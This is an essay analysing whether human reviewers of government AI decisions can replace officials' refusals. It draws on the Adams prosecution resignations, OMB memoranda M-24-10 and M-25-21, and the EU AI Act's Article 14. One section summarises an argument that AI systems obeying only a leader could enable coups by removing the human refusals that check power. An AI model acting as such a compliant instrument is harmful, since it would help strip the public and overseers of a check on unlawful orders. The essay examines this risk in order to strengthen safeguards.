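# Human Review of Government AI Decisions as a Substitute for Official Refusal

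## What an official's refusal does, and what a reviewer would have to do to replace it

Human review of government AI decisions is a safeguard in which a person can accept or reject what a software system decides or recommends about someone's rights or livelihood. Typical cases are whether a family keeps a benefit, whether an applicant gets a visa, or whom the police investigate first. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, required human oversight of certain systems in a 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, and again in its 2025 replacement, M-25-21. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has a similar aim for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

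A required reviewer (the person an agency must appoint under such a rule) is usually there to catch the system's mistakes. The officials who used to do the system's work caught mistakes too, but they also occasionally refused to take part in an action because they held it unlawful or gravely wrong. Such refusal is rare and often ends the official's career. An agency that automates a step can lose this kind of refusal without anyone deciding to give it up. Whether a required reviewer can replace it depends on what refusal does.

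### Why an order needs other people

A minister who orders a family out of public housing relies on other people to carry out the eviction. A lawyer drafts the notice, a manager signs it, a clerk registers it, and someone turns up at the door with a van and a locksmith. Any of them can refuse. Most never do, partly because each expects the rest to comply. *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, an article on how leaders turn a government to their own ends, describes the rule that settles what counts as law, and who counts as a leader, as a convention that officials follow because they expect other officials to follow it. If that is right, one open refusal matters beyond the act refused, because it gives colleagues a reason to doubt that everyone else will comply.

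In some settings, refusal is a duty. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people often expect subordinates to question or override illegal orders, such as commands to harm civilians.

### The prosecutors and the mayor

In September 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Eric Adams, then the mayor of New York, on five counts, including bribery and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, directed Danielle Sassoon, who led the US attorney's office in Manhattan, to have the case dismissed "without prejudice", which would let the government bring the charges again. Bove argued that the timing of the charges and the public conduct of Sassoon's predecessor had compromised the case, and that the prosecution kept the mayor from helping with immigration enforcement. As Judge Dale Ho (2025) later recorded in *United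 States of America v. Eric Adams*, Bove also wrote that the department had reached its conclusion without assessing the strength of the evidence.

Sassoon did not file the motion. Two days after the order, she gave Attorney General Pamela Bondi her reasons in *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (Sassoon, 2025). She regarded the dismissal as a trade of leniency for political help, and she thought an open threat to charge Adams again would give the department leverage over him. She could find no argument for the motion that a lawyer could make to a court in good faith. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider.

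Bove accepted the resignation on 13 February, moved the case to Washington and put two of the New York prosecutors on leave. Five more lawyers resigned that day, including the acting head of the department's corruption unit, the Public Integrity Section, and the official who oversaw that unit. Hagan Scotten, one of the New York prosecutors, resigned at about the same time. He wrote that Bove would no doubt find someone to file the motion, but "it was never going to be me". Michigan Public's *Fallout from Eric Adams case continues at the Justice Department* (2025) quotes this line in its account of the seven departures.

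On 14 February, according to press reports that Ho cites, Bove gave the remaining lawyers of the Public Integrity Section an hour to choose which of them would file the motion to dismiss. Edward Sullivan, a senior lawyer there, agreed to do it. The department could not ask for the dismissal without signed paperwork, according to ABC News' *DOJ files motion to dismiss charges in Mayor Eric Adams' case*. The motion filed that evening carried the names of Sullivan, Antoinette Bacon of the Criminal Division, and Bove.

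Bove then had to defend the motion at a hearing on 19 February. Talking Points Memo reported that he sat alone at the prosecution table, while the two career lawyers who had put their names to the case stayed away. According to Bloomberg Government's *Adams Judge Taps Lawyer to Review DOJ Move to Drop Charges*, he told the court that he was there "as the decision maker", and Ho questioned the two sides for more than an hour. On 2 April Ho dismissed the case with prejudice, so the government could never revive the charges in the indictment.

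Not everyone accepts that Sassoon was right. Adams and his lawyers denied any bargain, and Bove told her that she had no discretion to read the Constitution against the policies of an elected president and a Senate-confirmed attorney general. The objection is serious, because an official can be wrong about the law, and a civil service that refused whatever it disliked would leave voters with very little say. The legal commentator David Lat gives what seems the best answer in *S.D.N.Y. U.S. Attorney Resigns Over The Eric Adams Case*. He argues that the superior may get his motion but isn't entitled to have any particular prosecutor file it, and that once the career staff have stepped aside, the president has to take responsibility for the decision. On this view, an official's refusal doesn't veto the act but passes it, and the blame for it, up to the person who wants it done.

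### Four effects of refusal

What Sassoon did had four separate effects, and a reviewer might reproduce some of them without the others.

- Noticing: an official sees that the instruction is unlawful.
- Withholding: the act does not happen at that official's hands.
- Forcing a replacement: the superior has to find somebody else, or do it personally.
- Leaving a record: other people can learn that someone refused, and why.

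Before Sassoon could refuse the order, she had to notice what was wrong with it, and she could not have done that from the case file. She thought the evidence against Adams was strong, and Bove had not assessed it. She objected to the reason for the order. To see that problem, she needed the order itself, the department's rules on political neutrality and some knowledge of how the order came about. She had attended a meeting on 31 January at which, by her account, Adams's lawyers pressed for something close to a trade and Bove had notes taken by a member of her team collected.

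Withholding achieved the least. Bove gave the order on a Monday and had his motion on the Friday. Seven resignations bought four days.

The search for a replacement did him more damage. He tried two offices, lost experienced people in both, and ended up signing and arguing the motion himself. That deters the next superior with a doubtful order to some extent, though nobody can say how much. Leaving aside their legal protections, resigning is also easier for a prosecutor with a law licence and other job offers than for a benefits clerk with a mortgage.

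The record probably mattered most. Outside groups attached Sassoon's letter and Bove's memorandum to their briefs, and Ho quoted both at length. He closed the case for good because the government could otherwise hold the charges over the mayor, and Sassoon had made a similar argument. He might have reached that conclusion from the department's motion alone. But he also described part of his task as exposing the department's reasons and leaving the public to judge them, and the two documents gave him a good deal of material for that.

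Ho was himself a reviewer. Federal rules require a court's leave before prosecutors can drop an indictment, so the motion reached him before it took effect. He had time, legal training and complete independence from the department. He found no evidence that the prosecutors had acted from improper motives, and he called the department's first rationale pretextual. But he could not make the government prosecute. He explained that if a single prosecutor wants to drop a case for bad reasons, a court can refuse and the department can assign someone else, but if the department itself wants to drop it, the court has nobody to send it back to. So a very good reviewer noticed the problem, left a record and changed the terms of the dismissal, but the prosecution still ended.

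### The argument that automation removes the need for cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed the help of many people, especially soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. The leader has to persuade, pay or frighten them, and may fail. AI systems that can do their work remove the need to win them over. If those systems obey only the leader, nobody is left in the chain whose refusal would matter.

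Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, that each has a 95 per cent chance of complying, independently of the rest, and that the superior cannot replace any of them. The chance that the order gets through is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. If software does nine of the ten steps and always complies, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Real officials watch each other, and superiors do replace people, as Bove did, so the true numbers would differ. Each automated step would still remove a chance of refusal, and with nine steps automated, only the one remaining official could stop the order.

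Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about coups and about systems far more capable than those needed to process housing claims. Their argument still applies to ordinary administration, where an agency can use a fairly simple program to remove the clerk from one step of one procedure.

One response is to design AI systems that refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. Such a system might recognize an unlawful instruction and refuse to carry it out. But, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* observes, most people agree that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot be morally responsible for what they do. A system that refuses has no career to give up, and its owner may be able to reconfigure it. The other response, which governments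 have written into their rules, is to keep a person involved in the decision.

### A mistake and an unlawful rule

What that person can do there depends on the question the agency asks. Suppose a statute grants a housing benefit to every tenant below a certain income. A system checks the claims each month and stops paying tenants who no longer qualify.

In March the AI system stops a tenant's payments because it has confused her with a neighbour of the same name who has started a well-paid job. A reviewer opens the file, sees that their dates of birth differ and restores the payments. This is an override, in which a reviewer rejects or changes one output. The agency welcomes it because it also wanted the right answer.

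In April the head of the agency adds a rule that any tenant who has appealed against the agency in the past year loses the benefit. Nothing in the statute allows this. The system stops payment to the same tenant, who appealed within that period. The reviewer checks the file for errors and finds that the name and date of birth are right, the appeal is on record, and the system has applied the rule as written. A reviewer who checks only for accuracy therefore has no reason to reject the decision.

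The motion to dismiss the Adams case would also have passed a check against a list of possible errors. It named the right defendant and the right indictment, an official with authority over the case had decided on it, and Mayor Adams had consented in writing.

If the April reviewer sees what is wrong and overrides the system, one tenant keeps her home. But if the rule catches 10,000 tenants and the agency divides them among twenty reviewers, a reviewer who rejects all 500 of her files still leaves 9,500 cuts in place. Her supervisor can notice the unusual number on a dashboard and give her queue to a colleague within hours, whereas Bove needed four days to get past the lawyers' refusals and lost seven lawyers from two offices. The agency's records would show 500 corrections to the system's output, which looks like a technical fault. Her overrides would amount to a refusal only if she also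 objected to the rule itself, to someone with the power to withdraw it, in a form that people outside the agency might one day read.

The four effects therefore place different requirements on a reviewer's post. She can notice an unlawful rule only if she sees the rule as well as the file, and if judging the rule is part of her job. She can withhold the act only if nothing happens until she approves it. Her refusal forces the superior to look for a replacement only if the agency cannot reroute her cases or switch the review off. For her refusal to leave a useful record, the agency must keep her reasons and someone outside the agency must be able to obtain them.

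### Review before the decision and after it

Withholding also depends on timing. Under prior review, a person sees the tenant's file before the payment stops and can keep it going. Later review starts with a complaint or appeal, after the decision has taken effect and the rent is overdue. The reviewer can then restore the benefit and order back payment, but this does not return the flat if the landlord has already evicted the tenant. Many people never complain, because they do not understand the letter or assume the computer was right. The April rule makes this worse, because a tenant who appeals loses the benefit.

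Later review has one advantage, which is that the reviewer is more likely to notice a problem with the rule itself. A prior reviewer sees single files, usually without hearing from the person affected. A later reviewer hears the tenant's side and, after forty complaints about the same rule, may start to question it. An appeal body that can rule on legality could strike the rule down for all 10,000 tenants at once, whereas overriding individual decisions would leave it in place. But if the appeal form covers only whether the agency applied its rule correctly, the later reviewer will look up the November appeal, find it, and uphold the cut.

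## What the two OMB memoranda require

The two OMB memoranda set conditions, including human review, on federal agencies' use of certain AI systems. Neither deals with refusal. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, listed fifteen "minimum practices" and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt them or stop using the systems concerned. Shalanda Young was then OMB's director. Russell Vought, the director a year later, rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21 and dated 3 April 2025, which cut the list to seven.

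OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced M-25-21 as of autumn 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026 and still took its definition of high-impact AI from M-25-21. OMB issued another AI memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025, but it concerns the political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

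### M-24-10, clause by clause

The main clause on oversight required agencies to review their "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI systems and identify any decisions in which the AI was "not permitted to act without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". Rights-impacting systems were those whose output weighed heavily in decisions about someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Young did not list the decisions that needed this oversight, so an agency that reviewed its systems and found none would have complied with the clause as written.

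If an agency found such a decision but nobody could step in quickly enough, the system had to have a fail-safe that kept the risk of serious harm low. The memorandum's example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. A monthly check on housing claims is not that urgent, since a clerk can usually take a day to review a file.

Agencies also had to train each system's operators to interpret its output and to combat automation bias. Young defined this bias as a tendency to favour a machine's suggestions too much and to ignore, or not look for, information that contradicts them. The training had to be specific to the product and repeated at intervals the agency chose.

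A footnote advised agencies to notify a user, wherever feasible, before the AI took an action that significantly affected her. After an adverse decision, such as the denial of a benefit, agencies had to notify the person affected. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where one existed, information on the right to appeal. Agencies could delay it where immediate notice made no sense, for instance during an active criminal investigation.

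Agencies had to give anyone who wanted to contest the result timely "human consideration" and a remedy "if appropriate". They could use an existing appeal process. This duty applied only where practicable and consistent with other law, but an agency that could not offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight.

The last of the fifteen practices let people opt out of the AI and choose a human alternative. The White House's example, as DataGuidance reported it, was a traveller who declines a face scan at airport security without being delayed or losing her place in the queue. In the housing example, the tenant could have asked for a clerk to check her claim from the start, which might have prevented the confusion with her neighbour.

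The exceptions were fairly wide. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from a system they used solely against fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or in a criminal investigation. An agency's chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, could also waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship.

### What M-25-21 kept, reworded and dropped

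The White House presented the 2025 policy as a break with a "risk-averse approach", a phrase quoted in Engadget's *The White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use*. M-25-21 keeps more of its predecessor than that suggests, but its clauses on review are much less detailed.

Vought's memorandum merges the two older categories into one, "high-impact AI", and requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Agencies no longer have to identify the decisions that AI may not make alone. The wording would allow one agency to decide that suitable oversight of a benefits system means a clerk who approves each cut before it happens, and another to settle for a manager who looks at the monthly totals.

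M-24-10 required a fail-safe where human intervention was not practicable. M-25-21 drops that condition and requires a fail-safe only when the fail-safe itself is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. Vought kept the footnote about the safety mechanism, although it illustrates the condition he removed.

Both memoranda also call for periodic human review, which examines the system as a whole rather than individual decisions and can be done without opening the tenant's file. Young's memorandum called for this review at least once a year and after every significant modification, with new tests and the involvement of an internal authority that had not built or run the system. Vought's calls for testing and periodic review "where feasible" and sets no minimum interval.

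The two memoranda have similar requirements on appeals. M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure that people have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects, "when appropriate". This requirement is broader than the earlier memorandum's in that it covers every high-impact system, not only rights-impacting AI. But an agency that can't offer an appeal no longer has to provide another form of oversight instead.

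M-25-21 drops the requirement that agencies notify individuals of adverse decisions. The ACLU (2025), leading a coalition of advocacy groups, had urged OMB to keep it in a letter of March 2025, a month before the memorandum came out. Other laws may still require an agency to tell the tenant that her benefit has stopped, but not necessarily that an AI system was involved. Without knowing this, she has less reason to suspect a mistaken identity.

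Under the later memorandum, an agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system, and the official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must identify any concerns, and the signing official must receive the reviewer's comments. M-24-10 also required an independent evaluation, but not a signature.

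| Matter | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of decisions | Agency identifies decisions that AI may not take without additional oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Reworded |
| Fail-safe | Compulsory where immediate human intervention is not practicable | Only when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices | Reworded |
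| Operator training | Must address automation bias | Must address "associated risks" | Automation bias dropped |
| Human review of the whole system | At least yearly and after significant modifications | Periodic, where feasible | Reworded |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Compulsory, with limited room for delay | None | Dropped |
| Human review on complaint | Where practicable, with other oversight if no appeal is possible | When appropriate, with no substitute | Reworded |
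| Opt-out to a human | Where practicable, with exceptions for fraud and crime | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped for ordinary use |
| Signature accepting the risk | None | Compulsory before deployment | Added |
| Pilot exemption | No general exemption | Available on conditions | Added |
| Principal-basis test | Applies | Applies | Kept |
| Grounds for a waiver | Greater overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | The same | Kept |
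| Rights for the public | None | None | Kept |

### Which systems the safeguards cover

All of this applies only if the system meets the principal-basis test. Under M-24-10, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis for a decision or action concerning a specific individual or entity" and the decision had a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on rights, opportunities or access to services. M-25-21 uses nearly the same definition for high-impact AI and extends it to safety, critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

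Neither memorandum specifies how much influence an output must have on a decision to count as "a principal basis" for it. Because both use "a" rather than "the", an output can presumably qualify alongside other grounds for the decision.

If the housing software stops the payment itself, its output is plainly a principal basis for the decision. It plainly isn't if the software only sorts the day's claims by postcode and a clerk then decides each one. The case is harder when the software marks a tenant as "probably ineligible" and the clerk reads the mark and the last two payslips before she stops the payment. The mark might have settled the matter, or the payslips might have been enough without it. The agency decides whether the mark was a principal basis, and it has a reason to decide that it wasn't, because the safeguards then don't apply.

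In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring policy, gave its own interpretation for recruitment. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the result. If officials merely ratify the output without consulting the underlying record, the use is high-impact.

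Oddly, under OPM's logic, a conscientious reviewer takes the system outside the rules that require human oversight. That logic is defensible, since an official who decides the case herself is close to the official the system would otherwise have replaced. But it depends on how she works on an ordinary day with a full queue, and the agency usually classifies the system before anyone can observe that. Vought also noted that a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the presence of a reviewer alone should not determine the classification.

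In *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use*, the privacy group EPIC praised M-24-10 for going further than most American AI rules, but asked OMB to widen the test to cover systems beyond those that serve as a principal basis for a decision.

To save agencies some of this argument, both memoranda list uses that OMB presumes to need the safeguards. The 2025 list includes:

- decisions on federal benefits, including continued eligibility, and the detection of benefit fraud;
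- risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole;
- risk assessments for immigration, asylum, detention and travel approval;
- hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal in federal employment.

The 2025 list omits several uses that were on the 2024 list, including tenant screening, child custody recommendations and software that claims to detect emotion or deception. The tenant's case falls under tenant screening. The omitted uses can still be high-impact under the general definition, but agencies no longer presume that they are.

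The presumption has also become weaker. Young applied it to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision, which covered the system that marks tenants as probably ineligible. Only the chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, after a documented risk assessment. The 2025 list applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that it must first decide whether the AI is a principal basis before the presumption applies. M-25-21 softens this by requiring an official who decides that a use in a listed category is not high-impact to notify the chief AI officer in writing, but that official need not be the chief AI officer.

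Both memoranda also exclude from "AI" any system whose behaviour is set entirely by rules that people wrote, and they apply only to the AI functions of a larger system. Matching tenants to employment records may well involve machine learning, so the March mix-up over the tenant's name could fall under the safeguards. The unlawful April rule against tenants who have appealed needs only one line of ordinary code. If a programmer adds that line outside the AI component, the agency could argue that neither memorandum requires anybody to review it.

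### Exemptions, waivers and the duty to stop

Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, and neither applies its minimum practices to the intelligence agencies. Vought encourages those agencies to follow the practices anyway. The exemptions include some of the settings where an unlawful order could do the most harm, although other policies govern AI there.

M-25-21 adds an exemption for pilots. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. When possible, people who may interact with the system must have enough notice to choose whether to take part, which is the only opt-out the memorandum keeps. Vought set no maximum length or number of participants, so a "limited" pilot could presumably run for months and affect many claims.

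The waiver clause is almost the same in both memoranda. A chief AI officer may waive one or more requirements for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it remains valid. The agency publishes a summary and its reasons, as far as the law and government policy allow.

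These are real procedural constraints, but the second ground can be interpreted broadly. The clause doesn't distinguish delays caused by a slow review process from delays that arise because reviewers keep refusing approval. If the twenty housing reviewers refused to approve the April cuts and a backlog built up, the agency could try to argue that their review was the impediment. The chief AI officer, who would rule on that argument, also has a duty to promote AI in the agency. M-24-10 gave chief AI officers both tasks too, but in 2025 the White House described their role as "change agents and AI advocates", according to Engadget.

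An agency that neither complies nor obtains a waiver must stop using the AI. M-24-10 set a deadline of 1 December 2024, which OMB could extend by up to a year, but OMB rescinded the memorandum four months after the original deadline. M-25-21 then gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the new practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies must also stop any use whose risk they can't properly mitigate.

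On paper, this is the strongest provision in either memorandum because it withdraws the whole system, not just one output. But the tenant cannot trigger it. A footnote in each text, mostly about what happens if a court blocks part of the memorandum, states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If the agency skips the required review, she can't demand it under the memorandum alone and would need a statute or a constitutional claim.

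### What the wording leaves a reviewer able to do

Both memoranda set a minimum grade for the chief AI officer, but neither specifies who reviews decisions. The reviewer could be a lawyer, a benefits clerk or a contractor, with ten files a day or four hundred. The memoranda also set no standard of review, so an agency could call it oversight whether the reviewer must decide the claim afresh from the documents or only glance at the output for obvious mistakes.

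Without a standard, whether she notices an unlawful rule depends largely on luck. Training under M-24-10 would have warned her against trusting the machine too much, which helps with the confused identities in March but much less in April, when the machine has applied its instructions correctly. The periodic reviews of the whole system come closer to addressing this, since both memoranda include the lawfulness of a resulting decision among the risks of using AI, and M-25-21 directs agencies to watch for effects that may violate civil rights law. An official who saw that nearly everyone losing the benefit had recently appealed might well ask why. But Young excluded problems that would exist with any other software, and an unlawful eligibility rule is such a problem.

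A reviewer's power to withhold an official act depends on when she sees the file. M-24-10 offered two routes to review before the act. The oversight clause covered decisions the agency had identified, and the opt-out gave the case to a person before the AI had decided anything. The right to contest a decision applied only after it was made. In M-25-21, only the phrase about suitable oversight can lead to prior review, but that phrase doesn't require agencies to provide it. An agency could plausibly comply by stopping 10,000 payments and having staff look at the complaints afterwards.

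If the reviewer sees the file in time and refuses, neither memorandum prohibits her manager from passing the file to a colleague, moving her to other work or marking her down for low output. Both memoranda preserve officials' authority under other laws, so any protection has to come from those laws.

Refusing to sign the impact assessment is a better way for an official to force a superior to find somebody else. An official who thinks a system is unlawful can decline to accept the risk, and the agency then has to find another signatory or leave the system switched off. The department in the Adams case similarly needed a name on the motion and had trouble finding one. The comparison is weaker, though, because Vought directs agencies to place the acceptance of risk at the "lowest appropriate level", where replacements may be easier to find, and because the signature comes before deployment,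 when the April rule doesn't yet exist. Adding the rule might count as a "significant modification" and reopen the assessment, but the agency could treat it as a routine update to the eligibility settings.

The memoranda create public records, including summaries of waivers and, for most agencies, a yearly inventory of AI uses, but neither requires an agency to keep a reviewer's reasons or count her overrides. The independent reviewer's comments go into the impact assessment, which M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish. M-24-10 suggested that agencies consult federal employee groups and unions about rights-impacting systems, but the corresponding list in M-25-21 omits them. M-25-21 does require, "where appropriate", a way for a system's end users to submit feedback. A reviewer who objects to the April rule could probably use it. The agency would have to consider her comment in its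 decisions about the system, but it would not have to answer her or tell anyone outside the agency that she had objected.

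## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, and what binds until it applies

The EU AI Act lists the reviewer's powers, which the OMB memoranda leave largely to each agency. The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems are mainly those for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, policing, migration, education and hiring. The housing system in the earlier examples would fall under public benefits.

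In July 2026, days before these duties were due to start, the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Public authorities generally have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. Until the duties apply, a tenant in the EU has to rely mainly on data protection law.

### What the provider must make possible

Most of Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so it applies first to the provider, the body that develops or markets the system. The agency that uses the system is the deployer, and an agency that builds its own software is both provider and deployer.

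The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
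- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The first three would help the March reviewer notice that the system had confused the tenant with her neighbour, if the screen showed the records the system had relied on.

The fourth is more explicit than anything in the two memoranda, but it is a requirement about the product. The software must let the reviewer reject an output; the requirement does not cover what her manager does when she has rejected 500 of them. The phrase "in any particular situation" also suits single files better than policies such as the April rule against tenants who had appealed.

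A stop button could do more than any number of overrides. If the April reviewer pressed it in time, all 10,000 cuts would wait, which is much closer to withholding the act. But Article 14 does not specify who in the agency gets the button or how soon a manager may switch the system back on. It is also unclear what a "safe state" is for a benefits system. An industrial robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a halted benefits system might keep paying everyone until a person has looked at the files, or it might pay nobody. The provider has to choose between these when it designs the system, and if it chooses badly, a reviewer who stops the system will harm the tenants she meant to protect.

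Article 14 also states that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that a reviewer's task therefore goes beyond errors of accuracy. This gives the April reviewer an argument that the memoranda mostly don't give her. A rule that takes a benefit away from people because they appealed probably interferes with their right to an effective remedy, so she could claim that objecting to it is part of her job. The agency could reply that her job is to guard against the AI, and that the rule came from the head of the agency. Article 14's wording slightly favours her, because it covers risks that "may emerge when" someone uses the system as intended or misuses it in a foreseeable way, and doesn't require the system to cause them.

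For most systems, however, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider might design the housing system to hold each cut until a clerk approves it, or to send cuts out automatically while a supervisor has a dashboard and a stop button. A provider that chose the second design would have to argue that it is proportionate when people can lose their homes, but the article does not rule it out in advance.

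### What the agency must add

The deployer's main duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. On paper, this goes well beyond the OMB memoranda, which do not specify who reviews decisions. A clerk who needs her supervisor's permission for every override arguably lacks the authority the Act requires.

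But the same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The agency can still decide how many files she gets in a day and who gets them if she refuses.

Article 26 requires more record-keeping. An agency must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. Depending on the system's design, the logs might show that the April reviewer rejected 500 cuts and when, but the article doesn't require the agency to keep her reasons. Agencies must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. M-25-21 dropped the nearest American equivalent, the notice of an adverse decision.

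The strongest duty is to suspend the system and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises such systems. It applies when an agency has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Once a reviewer has written to her superiors that the April rule violates tenants' rights, the agency can hardly claim later that it had no reason for concern. Its report would bring in someone from outside, as Sassoon's letter eventually did. But the duty to suspend and report falls on the agency, whose head wrote the rule, and Article 26 gives the reviewer no channel of her own for reporting the risk.

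### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires human approval before the deployer can act.

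It also makes a refusal somewhat harder to get around. If one of the two declines to confirm the match, a superior who wants to go ahead has to find someone else who will.

How much the second person adds depends on how independently the two work. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in twenty-five. If the second person can see that the first has agreed, or if the same strong resemblance fools them both, the rate rises towards one in five.

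The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A police force cannot grant itself this exception, because the exception needs a basis in law, but a legislature could presumably grant it to every police force in the country.

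Article 26 partly compensates for this when police search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They do not need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the data linked to it. They also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

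The judge in this procedure is in a position rather like Judge Ho's in the Adams case. She is independent of the body that wants to act, and no police manager can give her file to a more willing colleague. But she decides only whether the police may use the system for that search. Someone in the police still has to judge whether the face it finds is the right one.

### Systems outside these rules

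A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
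- it only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation, so the housing system would probably remain high-risk.

The provider makes this assessment itself before the system goes on the market, and no authority has to check it first. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a notable gap in protection. A provider may honestly intend a system only to support a human decision, but the staff who use it may follow its output anyway. The duty concerning automation bias would not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. The profiling rule, which they do not discuss at this point, narrows the gap but does not close it. Software that merely summarises a tenant's file for a clerk might count as preparatory and might not profile anybody. If the summary leaves out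 a payslip and the clerk is too busy to open the file, she will decide without seeing the payslip.

The provider judges whether the exemption applies and has a reason to choose the answer that brings fewer duties, as the agency does under the principal-basis test in the OMB memoranda. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a provider that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment, produce it if a national authority asks, and register the system in a public EU database, though with a shorter entry than before.

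Article 2 excludes other systems from the Act entirely, including those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2026 amendments to Article 2 did not change this exclusion. Because it is limited to systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, the Act should still apply when the ordinary police use a face-matching system they share with an intelligence service.

### A duty to be aware

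Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias will do much as it stands, though it looks like a remedy for rubber-stamping, or approval without an independent look at the case. As far as they know, no earlier provision of EU law explicitly names a cognitive bias, and the drafting history hardly explains why the legislators named only this one.

Laux and Ruschemeier first object that the Act places its duty on automation bias on the provider. Psychologists have linked automation bias to the design of the screen and the information on it, but also to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people are accountable for the results. The provider controls the screen and the manual, while the deployer controls most of the other factors. The Act names the provider because it builds on product safety law, which regulates a product mainly through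 its maker. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of notification, so that a sentence about automation bias in the manual would seem to satisfy it. For a reviewer with 500 files to get through, the workload probably matters much more than that sentence.

They propose to read Articles 14 and 26 together. If reviewers must have the necessary training and support, and the Act treats automation bias as a serious risk, then the agency should also have to counter the causes of that bias that it controls. This reading seems sensible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and a court might decide that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to require the agency to counter it.

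Enforcement is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a warning is not enough, and automation bias could itself be evidence of a breach. But a single decision rarely proves that automation bias occurred. If the March reviewer overlooks the neighbour's date of birth, she may have trusted the machine too much, or she may have misread a digit. To tell the difference, an investigator would need a pattern across many decisions, or an experiment that recreated her working conditions, which would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical route. An expert could examine what the agency told its reviewers and check the time stamps to see whether they approved each file within seconds.

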